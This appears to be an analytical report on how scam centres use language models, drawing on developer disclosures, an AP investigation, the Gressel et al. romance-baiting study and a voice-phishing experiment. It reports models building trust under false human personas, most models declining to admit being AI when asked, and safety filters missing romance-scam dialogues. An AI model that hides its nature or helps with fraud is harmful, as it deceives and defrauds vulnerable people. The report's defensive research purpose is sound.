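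The scammers got other details wrong. They claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised their work, but the court tries people for crimes such as genocide and does not recover stolen savings, and the United States is not a member. The forged card was from the New York State Bar Association, a voluntary body, so membership does not prove that a lawyer is licensed. Some of the firms gave street addresses that do not seem to exist. ChatGPT could have identified most of these mistakes if somebody had asked, and it is unclear whether the claim about the court came from a worker or from the model. The scammers could produce good English without knowing much American law, and they may not have needed to know more, because their targets were desperate to get their money back. They promised to charge nothing until the targets had their money, then demanded a 15% "service fee" before releasing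 it. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings, so OpenAI is not the only source of evidence that the scam existed.

The third case is closest to the Korean ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. OpenAI found it through a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance and gambling schemes, and some of its members posed as police and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to build these personas, to write and translate messages, and to make images of passports and legal notices.

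OpenAI does not say which countries' police the network imitated, so nobody can judge how closely the notices resembled real ones. The pretext is crude, because in most countries a person pays a fine for a serious crime only after a court has convicted them. The Korean gangs, by contrast, copied a deposit that real defendants make. Still, the mixture of schemes suggests that a model may help gangs test new scams. A gang that can have a new persona, a set of papers and a translated opening message within an hour can try out a police scam with little effort and drop it if nobody pays.

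Much of the network's office work concerned its own staff, and help with such work lowers a gang's labour costs. Users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and translated discussions of visa overstays. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, and whether trafficked people could be prosecuted for the scams they had worked on. Users also produced social media adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet with free flights and meals. The adverts targeted people in India, according to *OpenAI*, a report on the case by the cybersecurity news site The Record.

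### The spread of languages in 2025

OpenAI's earlier cases involve a wider range of languages. In *Task scam* (2025), people apparently in Cambodia translated between Urdu and English while offering fake jobs as reviewers for luxury brands. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes Chinese speakers who approached men in Japanese and English, often by replying to their posts about golf. In *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), a gang probably based in Cambodia translated between Chinese and six other languages: English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole.

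A Chinese-run gang in Cambodia would have had trouble hiring people who write Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, but it may have been able to work there before ChatGPT by using Google Translate. That service is free and has covered Swahili and Haitian Creole since about 2010 and Kinyarwanda since 2020. The fair comparison is therefore between ChatGPT and older translation software, which could have produced intelligible versions of many of the messages because they were short sentences. ChatGPT is better at keeping a consistent tone over a long conversation, which probably matters more for romance scams than for job adverts, but nobody has measured the difference between the two tools in these languages.

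The gang's workers apparently kept a stock of standard texts for first contact and turned to ChatGPT when a person answered. OpenAI saw no sign that its models had written the first messages on WhatsApp and Telegram, which were routine and could go to every target.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reviewed that year's cases and concluded that gangs had mostly fitted AI into schemes they already ran, using it to translate, write messages and fill social media accounts. One Cambodian gang drew people into a WhatsApp group where half a dozen apparent investors were chatting about their trades. A worker had translated the entire conversation from Chinese in one block. A centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules and allocate desks and dormitory places, and some of its staff asked the chatbot about the penalties for online fraud.

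Many of these attempts failed even though the text was fluent. In the Urdu case, workers met so much scepticism that they asked the model to help them work out why targets had stopped replying, and OpenAI judged that few people paid. Some targets of the romance-baiting gang told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the gang's public comments drew no response.

### A captive worker in Myanmar

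Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (June 2026), an investigation that did not depend on a developer's records, follows Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a Malayalam speaker from southern India whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed there as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons.

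Records he smuggled out cover about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a port officer in Argentina and a pastry chef in Turkey. That is about 1,700 people a day, many times the number he could talk to, so most can only have been names on a list or people who received a first message. The Associated Press calls them victims but does not report how many sent money.

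The Ella persona was well suited to machine translation. A Kyrgyz farmer does not expect a woman from Singapore to write perfect Kyrgyz, and he does not know how Singaporeans flirt, so odd phrases are less likely to make him suspicious. Someone posing as a prosecutor has to sound like a native. Scams that use a foreign admirer can therefore spread to many countries with little localisation beyond translation.

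Koorimannil worked with a platform called KT. The platform supported his conversations and monitored his performance, according to *Incident 1588* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. He said that his captors at the Tai Chang compound beat him for poor results and that he paid 500,000 rupees (US$5,300) for his release.

KT also sells the translation tool that C4ADS examined. The C4ADS study, *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), identifies the four services behind it as Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the South Korean program Papago. A supervisor could have any stored chat translated into Chinese. KT also offered a role-play chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Workers could enter facts about a profession and get suggested replies in character, so someone with little schooling could pose as an engineer or a broker. CloudSeven, a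 program from a different supplier, monitored workers' screens and could connect to more than 20 models and model providers.

Much of this evidence comes from the programs' code, their websites and an advert for a freelance engineer, so it shows what the software could do but not how often workers used each function. Koorimannil's account fills part of that gap, because he wrote to people whose languages he did not speak. His is only one account, but Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* lists tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current or former scammers.

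The cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs found for the investigation that buyers of these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. Like the American figure for "AI-enabled" fraud, that total doesn't measure uplift.

The clearest example of a model supplying local knowledge comes from a worker who already spoke English. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan held for four months at KK Park, who posed as a Texan cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer when he wrote to American estate agents. His bosses gave him a script for each day of the week. He used the free version of ChatGPT for American expressions, and when an agent asked about a town's housing market, he pasted the question into ChatGPT and sent back a version of the answer. Reuters could not verify all of his story, but it matched the accounts of about a dozen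 other captives.

A Burmese man told Reuters that ChatGPT had transformed his work after it appeared in 2022. He said it let him court dozens of people at once, and he thought they trusted him more. His account is the closest these cases come to a before-and-after comparison, but it relies on his memory, and he was also gaining experience as a scammer at the time.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and others

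Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported a different way of supplying scammers, a romance-scam bot that was among its case studies in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The bot ran on Telegram and had more than 10,000 monthly users, according to the article *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. It advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence and helped people with weak English write flattering messages to targets in the United States, Japan and South Korea. One user uploaded a picture of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him. The user count does not show how much these people stole, but a developer who bans the one customer running such a service may cut off thousands of others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) still lists scams and fraud among seven areas in which the company stopped misuse between December 2025 and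 August 2026.

Meta owns WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, so it can see how scam messages reach victims. *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* (Paganini, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Meta announced it had removed 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres. Meta also announced that it had worked with OpenAI to disrupt one centre in Cambodia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that this centre used messages from ChatGPT to offer payment for fake likes, recruit people into a pyramid scheme or lead them to cryptocurrency investments. The 6.8 million accounts belonged to scam centres in general, so the figure doesn't show how many used AI. But Meta can observe both gangs that use a chatbot and gangs that don't, so it is better placed than any model developer to compare them.

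In the software that C4ADS took apart, KT had a built-in chatbot based on Google's Gemini, and CloudSeven's code could connect to Gemini and to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The code for connecting to Azure is weak evidence that any scammer used it. Google, like OpenAI, told reporters that it had robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing its tools, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

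The sources agree at least that scam centres use language models to translate. Myanmar Witness (2026), which monitors the compounds from outside, also observed that AI was widening the range of languages they work in. It is less clear how much extra money translation brings the centres.

### The limits of evidence from banned accounts

OpenAI knows about these gangs mainly from what they typed. When a worker pastes in a victim's message, the company sees part of a conversation, usually without its ending, and it can't see the banks and wallets that the money moves through. The "kill" values in Date Bait were sums that the gang hoped to collect, and workers who answer to a violent boss have good reason to exaggerate their prospects. OpenAI says it could not verify the amounts, but its account of Date Bait is inconsistent about the scale. It says in one place that the gang likely defrauded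 hundreds of people a month, and in another that the gang may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time, which is a much weaker claim.

OpenAI can also describe only the gangs it caught. Meta or WhatsApp tipped it off about some of them, and two happened to text an OpenAI investigator. Scammers who tell a chatbot what they do are easier to find than careful ones. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record in any developer's logs, and CloudSeven's list included several model families with downloadable versions, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. The gangs OpenAI hasn't found might be using AI more ambitiously than the ones it describes, or they might be earning just as much without it.

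After Associated Press reporters shared their findings, OpenAI identified and banned three accounts that had been supporting scams, which hints at how much detection misses. Each account could have belonged to a single worker or to a software seller with hundreds of customers.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. The estimate can only include fraud that OpenAI recognised, so the true ratio may be lower. It also counts someone checking a suspicious text message the same as a scam worker persuading a pensioner to hand over his savings.

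Neither OpenAI nor KT is a neutral judge of what the model adds. OpenAI benefits if its product turns out to be a minor convenience for criminals who would manage without it. KT and its competitors want scam bosses to believe that AI will make them rich, and Di Girolamo found that the customers in KT's testimonials were probably invented.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. None of these sources shows what the Date Bait gang would have earned if its Indonesian workers had typed their own replies. A ban could provide a rough answer, since it removes the model on a known date while the staff and adverts stay the same. OpenAI would have to combine its records with data on the gang's takings before and after the ban, from a bank, a wallet company or a firm that traces cryptocurrency. But a gang with software like CloudSeven could switch to another model the same day, so its takings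 might stay the same for that reason alone.

### Whether distribution matters more than the text

OpenAI believes that how a gang reaches its targets plays a significant part in a scam's success, however much AI the gang uses. It thinks targeted adverts were probably a key reason men responded to Date Bait, but says its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from political propaganda. A network linked to Russia used ChatGPT to write batches of social media posts, and OpenAI found that some posts drew tens of thousands of views while others in the same batch drew almost none. The popularity of the accounts that published them seemed to explain the difference. The comparison is reasonable because the same people used the same tool for all the posts. But it measures only views, and a scam earns nothing until a victim pays, which may happen only after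 he has exchanged hundreds of messages with scammers playing a receptionist and a mentor.

The number of victims is the number of people reached, times the share who respond, times the share of respondents who pay. If 100,000 men see an advert, 1% respond and 5% of those pay, there are 50 victims. Doubling the response rate through better targeting would raise that to 100, as would doubling the share who pay through better conversation. Whether targeting or conversation matters more depends on how far a gang can realistically improve each, and OpenAI gives no figures for either in Date Bait.

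Targeting was not enough in OpenAI's earlier case, from February 2025. The romance-baiting gang went after men over 40, many of them in medical professions, and picked out posts about golf, but it had many false starts. It was replying to posts that were sometimes years old, whereas Date Bait paid for its adverts, so paid adverts may reach victims better than manual effort does. Some of what a model adds to fraud is help with distribution. ChatGPT wrote the Date Bait adverts, and a gang in Nigeria asked it how to use social media adverts to reach wealthy people in Latin America.

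A sharp fall in a gang's takings after it lost access to language models would count against OpenAI's view, provided the gang kept buying the same adverts. So would a gang getting many more payments from men who talked to the model than from similar men who saw the same adverts but talked to unaided workers. OpenAI would be right if takings followed the advertising budget and hardly changed after a ban.

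Koorimannil's records are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument. His list of 50,000 people, from farmers to port officers, was barely targeted, and his bosses could use it only because software let a Malayalam speaker write to everyone on it. Older translation software might have worked nearly as well, but some translation software was essential. OpenAI's argument is more convincing for a gang like Date Bait, which had Indonesian speakers on its staff before it used a chatbot.

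## A study of romance-baiting: interviews, a seven-day experiment and filter tests

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with people doing the same job in romance-baiting. The records of OpenAI and other developers don't allow that comparison. The researchers also interviewed 145 people from inside the scam industry and tested whether automatic filters detect this kind of scam. They come from universities in India, Italy, Australia and Israel, and include Ivan Franceschini and Ling Li, who co-wrote *Scam*. They released the paper in December 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, in August 2026.

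The study concludes that gangs may be able to automate romance-baiting at full scale. The interviews are its best part. The experiment drew more attention, but its most quoted result is based on how 22 people responded to two small requests.

### The interviews

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers spoke to 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people with other roles, including team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. They found these people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and interviewed only those who were physically safe and well enough to take part. They also interviewed five victims they met through a Chinese support group. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews, so the quotations in the paper may not be word for word.

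A sample like this leans towards people who got out. Survivors also have a reason to play down their own part in the fraud, and several said that somebody else took the victim's money. But the managers had no such reason to agree, and the paper's account of who did what also draws on them. According to the appendix, 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic handover from junior to senior staff, although the main text attributes this description to all of them.

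Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages: Hook (first contact), Line (weeks or months of building trust) and Sinker (the theft). They worked out who did which job in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing figures confirmed by personnel staff. About 87% of the staff, or some 260 people, handled first contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so managed the division, took victims' money, laundered it and ran the computers.

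Most of the junior work followed a script. A Malaysian survivor from Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, said workers had to learn a target's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. Managers gave workers dialogues to copy and paste. Once a target trusted the worker, a senior colleague took over the account.

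Like Ella from Singapore, the personas needed little local knowledge. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, which the gang chose because most men wouldn't ask much about it.

The abstract extends the finding from this division to the whole industry, stating that 87% of "scam labor" consists of conversational tasks that a model could readily take over. But the figure comes from one employer and is a share of staff, not of hours or tasks. Junior workers also registered social media accounts and arranged video calls, which a text model can't do alone. The share would certainly be different in a Korean phone gang, whose members spend their time on live calls. Still, Koorimannil's account and the software that C4ADS examined also fit the description of the work as repetitive, written and closely supervised, so it is probably safe to generalise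 that most of the staff do this kind of work, even if the 87% figure does not apply elsewhere.

### What insiders said about ChatGPT

The researchers started asking systematically about AI in late 2024, so their evidence on it comes from 34 of the interviews. All 34 people said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned connecting through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. CloudSeven's software could connect to DeepSeek and Qwen, which are both Chinese models, so either gangs differ on this or some never used the option.

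Workers mainly used ChatGPT to translate, to polish the tone of a draft and to suggest replies based on the chat so far. The languages included Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. One worker, who claimed to speak no English, considered ChatGPT much better than Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones.

This testimony is weaker evidence of whether the messages sounded native. Gressel and colleagues write that ChatGPT let workers reach targets with "native-level proficiency", but somebody who speaks no English can't judge whether a message sounds like an American wrote it. The worker could usefully see whether people kept replying, but nobody counted the replies. The interviews also contain little about dialects or forms of address, so they don't show whether ChatGPT did much to localise the messages beyond making them fluent.

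At most 11 of the 34 people (fewer than 35%) described attempts to go further. Some gangs generated varied opening messages or shared collections of instructions that had worked well. Others tried having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a model running the whole trust-building stage alone.

A unanimous answer from 34 people is much stronger evidence if they came from many different gangs than if they came from three or four, and Gressel and colleagues don't give that breakdown. Their second paper, *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), describes the use of ChatGPT in the compounds as routine and institutionalised. It isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from the same group and also draws on 145 insider interviews.

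### A week of texting with two strangers

The experiment took place in early 2025. The researchers recruited volunteers from the first author's university, Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham in India, and networks connected to it. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o handling summaries and other background tasks. Participants didn't know that one partner was a program.

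All the chats were in English. The 22 people who finished came from 12 countries, and most had a university degree. The program played a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, and the human partners had similar personas. Both followed a week-long plan based on scammers' handbooks, but the researchers limited the chats to friendship, not romance. The model ran inside software that made its messages look more like casual texting, kept track of earlier days and restarted the conversation after a long silence.

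At the end, participants rated both partners on questions with a scale from 1 to 5. The model averaged 3.78 and the human 3.31, according to *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026, *Wired*). The p-value was 0.007, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both equally. Each participant rated both partners, so a generally trusting or suspicious person affects both scores, which makes the comparison more precise than one between two separate groups of 11.

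| Scale | What the questions asked about | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Confiding in the partner and feeling safe from hurt | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling closer, more positive or less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Trusting the partner and sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the scales above | 0.007 |

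The model's advantage was clearest in warmth. It also scored higher on reliability, but the evidence for that is weaker. This is a problem for a claim about fraud, because a victim who sends savings to an investment platform has to believe that the money will come back, and someone can be a good listener without inspiring that belief.

### Ten people and four people

On the seventh day, participants received a request from each partner to install an app. Gressel and colleagues report that 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's. With 22 participants, that corresponds to ten and four people.

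Each rate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, is about 27% to 65% for the model and 7% to 39% for the human. Ten more people enrolled but withdrew for lack of time or interest. Counting them as refusals, as a scammer would, lowers the rates to 31% and 13%.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. The right test for paired answers counts only the people who complied with one partner and refused the other. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the model, six people favoured the model and none favoured the human. That is as unlikely as a coin landing on the same side six times in a row, and gives a p-value of 0.03. If one of the four complied only with the human, the p-value rises to 0.07, and if all four did, it is 0.18. The result therefore passes the usual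 threshold of 0.05 only if all four also complied with the model, and Gressel and colleagues don't report whether they did.

The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity app and asked for a review, having mentioned two days earlier that it had been helping a friend improve the app. People may be more willing to do a friend a favour than to try a game, whoever asks. The researchers told Greenberg, correctly, that identical requests would have made participants suspicious, but they could have swapped the two apps and pretexts for half of the participants so that any difference between the apps cancelled out.

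It is also unclear how the researchers established that someone had complied. The paper refers to people who complied with a request to download and try the app, while Greenberg writes in places that they "agreed" to download it. Participants weren't allowed to send pictures, so the researchers presumably relied on their chat messages, and some participants may have said yes to be polite without downloading the app.

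The human partners were a weak baseline. Greenberg reports that the researchers described them as experts in romance scams, but according to the paper they were people from the university who did the texting as part of their regular work, after six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and often the threat of violence to motivate them. They call their human partners a conservative estimate of what a syndicate can do, which makes it harder to conclude that a model outperforms a syndicate.

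Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the model, which was nearly always available and wrote again after a silence. Its higher trust score may partly reflect this extra conversation, which makes it harder to tell whether the model writes better messages than a person. This matters less for estimating uplift, because a captive worker with dozens of chats open can't give each victim that much attention either. Several participants praised the model as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

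A more serious difficulty is that all 34 of the compound workers asked about AI already had ChatGPT to polish their messages. The experiment compares a model working alone with people trained to write their own messages, but a gang deciding whether to automate would compare the model with a worker who uses a chatbot. That worker might do as well as the model or better.

The study can't show how large locale-specific uplift is, because it tested only one language and didn't compare countries. An Indian engineer chatting in English with someone abroad is another persona that needs little localisation. The same program might do worse in Thai or Korean, where a wrong form of address stands out, or it might do just as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, though, so a current model would probably hold a better conversation.

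### Why participants didn't notice

Greenberg reports that only one participant worked out unprompted that a partner was a machine. Others had passing doubts. When the program forgot a name or introduced itself again, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the apology. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

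Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious after learning it. Hindsight can explain why people felt afterwards that they should have known, but not why they chose the right partner, since only about 11 would have done so by guessing. The conversations must have contained clues that people hadn't thought to look for. A warning might therefore help real victims, although they would have a harder task than the participants, who only had to choose between two partners.

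The researchers also tested whether models set up to play the human persona would admit to being an AI. They put each of five questions 20 times to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and none of the 300 answers contained an admission. Greenberg describes a July 2026 repeat in which newer models did somewhat better. Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted to being an AI when the questioner objected that the deception was unethical. When simply asked, ChatGPT answered honestly in fewer than half of conversations, and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it in either case.

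Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could test whether an online partner is human by setting tasks that people do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Such puzzles become harder to find as models improve. A human worker in a scam centre can also step in to solve the puzzle, which would reassure the victim without showing that the partner is honest.

### What the filters flagged

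Developers who build products on language models often run the text through a separate filter. The researchers tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Ethical rules prevented them from sending real victims' chats to these companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. The dialogues included first contact and trust-building but stopped before the theft. Three experts on romance-baiting read 40% of them to check that they were realistic.

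For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote 250 dialogues in each of three other categories: tax scams, in which a caller threatens the victim over unpaid tax; online-shopping scams, which involve a fake overpayment; and ordinary chat. A dialogue counted as flagged if at least one of its messages was flagged.

| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
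| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the detection rate for romance-baiting as 0.0%, although the filters flagged some of these dialogues. The researchers read the flagged dialogues and judged every flag to be a false alarm triggered by harmless text. In one case, OpenAI's filter classified a teasing compliment about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

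A flag can be useful even if the reason for it is wrong, provided it separates scams from innocent chats. OpenAI's tool flagged 47 romance-baiting dialogues and only one ordinary chat, but the length of the dialogues may explain the difference. A week-long dialogue has about 280 turns, and a filter that wrongly flags one message in 1,300 would flag about 19% of dialogues that long. It would flag a real couple who text that much just as often. A fair test would need innocent flirtations of the same length, and the paper doesn't describe any.

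The failure of the OpenAI and Google tools is not surprising, because their makers designed them mainly to catch abusive or otherwise harmful language. They missed the tax scams too. Llama Guard 3, which has categories that cover non-violent crime, is more informative. It caught nearly all the tax scams, which contain threats, deadlines and demands for money. A fake Korean prosecutor's script contains the same elements, so a filter of this type might well catch one, at least in written English. Applying the filter to a live phone call in Korean would be much harder.

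In the trust-building stage of romance-baiting, by contrast, the scammer sends messages that a real friend might also send, such as asking whether the victim has had lunch. They are part of a fraud only because of the sender's plan, which isn't in the text, so a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect it, however well it understands language. A stricter filter would only start blocking genuine messages between people who are fond of each other.

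Gressel and colleagues recommend filters that look for a pattern over weeks, such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investments. The handover limits how well this would work for a model's developer, who never sees the talk of investments if the model handles only the friendship and a manager types the pitch himself. Banks see the payment but not the friendship, while a messaging company can see that one phone number is messaging 60 strangers, even where encryption hides the words.

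### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told Greenberg that the study didn't reflect its current safeguards. The company said it had since introduced new systems for detecting fraud and a romance-scam test that it runs before every launch. It said Claude Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 97% of the simulated conversations in that test. The researchers answered that this figure probably applies to conversations that include a request for money, whereas they had studied the friendly part.

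Anthropic's published accounts of its tests mostly support the researchers on this point. In one romance-scam test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, a simulated user first asks for help with an honest dating profile and then for invented professional credentials. The model helped with the profile and refused the rest three times. That is a good result, but the request for false credentials revealed the user's intent, and a program that only chats with a lonely person for a week doesn't need to make such a request.

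Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the method. Experts write a description of a user with bad intentions, another Claude model plays that user, and Anthropic grades the conversation by rules specific to the type of harm. Anthropic found that the remaining failures in several areas came mostly from requests framed as harmless, which is roughly the weakness Gressel and colleagues describe. But the tests leave out the monitoring that Anthropic applies to real accounts. An account that runs hundreds of friendships under two names might get past the model, but a misuse investigator might still notice it. Neither the 97% nor the researchers' 0% measures how often that happens.

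### How close full automation is

Gressel and colleagues argue that full automation is more or less inevitable, because most of the labour is scripted text, a model builds trust at least as well as a person, existing filters don't flag the conversations, and model prices keep falling. Police pressure on the compounds gives gangs a further reason to replace workers who must be housed and guarded. Yet in the same paper they expect people to keep carrying out the theft itself. Their evidence supports this narrower forecast, in which models build the relationship and people take the money. Date Bait, which used an automated receptionist and human mentors, had already moved in that direction.

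Insiders said they keep people in the final stage because it is short, determines whether weeks of work bring in any money, and requires someone to improvise when a victim resists while also managing a fake trading platform. Some of these reasons reflect what models could do in 2024 and 2025, and current ones can manage much longer and more complicated tasks. But a boss also has to consider that the model's developer may close his account in the middle of a six-figure theft. A better model doesn't reduce that risk, though running a downloadable one on his own computers would.

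The senior staff could also become a bottleneck. In the Myanmar division, about 260 people supplied victims to fewer than 40 senior staff. If software doubled the number of victims ready to invest, the same people would have to handle twice as many or let some lose interest. Replacing 87% of the staff with a model would therefore save wages and space but not multiply the takings, unless the gang also found more people who could close a deal.

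The experiment provides little evidence about the step from friendship to theft. Installing a free app from an official store costs nothing, and the user can delete it a minute later, whereas romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gressel and colleagues say that their 46% doesn't predict financial losses. They add that the trust-building stage only has to produce enough trust for a handover, which is a fair defence of studying it separately. They would still need to know whether people befriended by a model later pay a human closer as often as people befriended by a human. No ethics board would approve testing this with people's real savings, but an experiment with a few dollars at stake would be possible.

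Unlike real targets, participants had also agreed to text every day. Most real targets stop replying within the first few messages, a stage the study left out. The study also ended after a week, when many real scams are still in their early stages. It couldn't test whether a model can keep its story consistent for three months, though better memory has probably made that easier since 2025.

Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. A rough calculation makes this believable for early 2025, when Anthropic charged about US$3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read a million tokens (word fragments). Suppose the program rereads 5,000 tokens of instructions and chat history before each reply and sends each victim 100 replies a day. That costs US$1.50 a day per victim, or US$45 a day for the 30 victims one worker might handle. A captive's food and bunk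 cost far less. But discounts for rereading the same text, or a cheaper model, could cut the bill by 90%, so cost is unlikely to remain an obstacle.

Captives also bring in money when they leave. One survivor got out of Myanmar after relatives paid US$40,000. Yisroel Mirsky, a computer scientist on the team, told Greenberg that gangs may not yet feel forced to automate, because their labour is free and they can collect ransoms. Gangs that replaced their captives with software would lose the ransom income.

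Data from the victims' side don't yet show how far scams have been automated. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit and found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the recipient to reply. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may have contributed, but the scam centres were also growing fast in those years, and the researchers could not tell which messages a model had written.

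Erin West, a former California prosecutor who runs the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, worries that automation would let gangs abandon their compounds, which are easy to spot, and work from a two-bedroom flat. Scammers who already work from such flats may automate first, because they have no captives to exploit or ransom.

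## AI-voiced scam calls: an experiment with 4,100 Americans

Romance-baiting scammers mostly type, but scammers who pose as prosecutors or relatives in trouble usually have to speak. A program that makes such calls typically converts the victim's speech to text, uses a language model to write a reply, and reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. Some newer models handle speech directly. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to these voices and estimated whether criminals could profit from them.

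### Five stories and six voice systems

The researchers recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, then rated the caller on five-point scales for qualities such as trustworthiness and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The recordings used voices from Google's Gemini, OpenAI's voice mode, a Llama speech model and the start-ups Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs, along with human voices for comparison. There were 37 versions, so about 110 people judged each one if the groups were roughly equal in size.

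The scam versions used five stories. Two concerned a MasterCard or Gmail account, one asked for a donation, one involved the police and a grandmother, and one featured a sister in distress speaking in a cloned voice. Overall, 16.5% of participants complied, counting everyone who answered "unsure" as well as those who said yes, so the share who firmly said yes must be lower.

The story made a large difference to compliance. Heiding and colleagues report it as odds ratios, which compare each scam's odds (the number of people who complied divided by the number who didn't) with those of the MasterCard scam. For the cloned sister, 36.1% complied, which gives odds of 0.56. Dividing by the reported ratio of 5.33 gives odds of about 0.11 for the MasterCard scam, or a compliance rate of roughly 10%. The odds ratio of 5.33 therefore corresponds to a compliance rate nearly four times as high for the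 sister's call.

| Story | Odds compared with the MasterCard scam | Would or might comply |
|---|---|---|
| MasterCard account | 1 | about 10% (calculated) |
| Gmail account | no significant difference | not calculated |
| Donation | about 3 | about 24% (calculated) |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 | about 25% (calculated) |
| Sister in distress | 5.33 | 36.1% (reported) |

The sister's call and the MasterCard call differ in both story and voice, so the ratio doesn't show how much the cloning added. The recording also can't have imitated each participant's own sister, so participants had to imagine that they knew the voice. This could make the scam look weaker than it would with a real clone, or stronger, because participants couldn't notice that the voice didn't sound like their sister's.

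*It Really Worked!*, a small study of cloned voices, came closer to the real situation than the American survey did. It used seven pairs of relatives or friends and replicated a scam call in a familiar person's cloned voice, from a trusted number that displayed the right name on the recipient's phone. The American survey had neither the familiar voice nor the familiar caller ID. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a compliance rate, however.

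The 16.5% could be too high or too low as a forecast of what happens on real calls. The survey participants received no call and could not lose money. They listened to the whole recording because they had agreed to, whereas many people ignore calls from unknown numbers or hang up after a few words. But a caller who keeps someone on the line for hours can wear down a person who would have said no to a short recording.

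A recording also can't answer questions. Much of a language model's work in a live call would be responding to a victim who asks for a name or says he wants to call his bank first. The experiment is therefore better evidence about synthetic voices and scam stories than about how well a model handles a suspicious victim.

### Why a good story mattered more than a good voice

In recordings unrelated to fraud, listeners rated Sesame's voice and the cloned ElevenLabs voice about as human-like as a real person's. But Heiding and colleagues found that how persuasive listeners considered the caller predicted compliance better than how human the caller sounded. This held whether or not listeners believed the caller was a person.

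Ratings were also lower when the same systems delivered a scam instead of a neutral message, in both recordings and transcripts. A transcript has no robotic voice, so the request itself must have made people wary.

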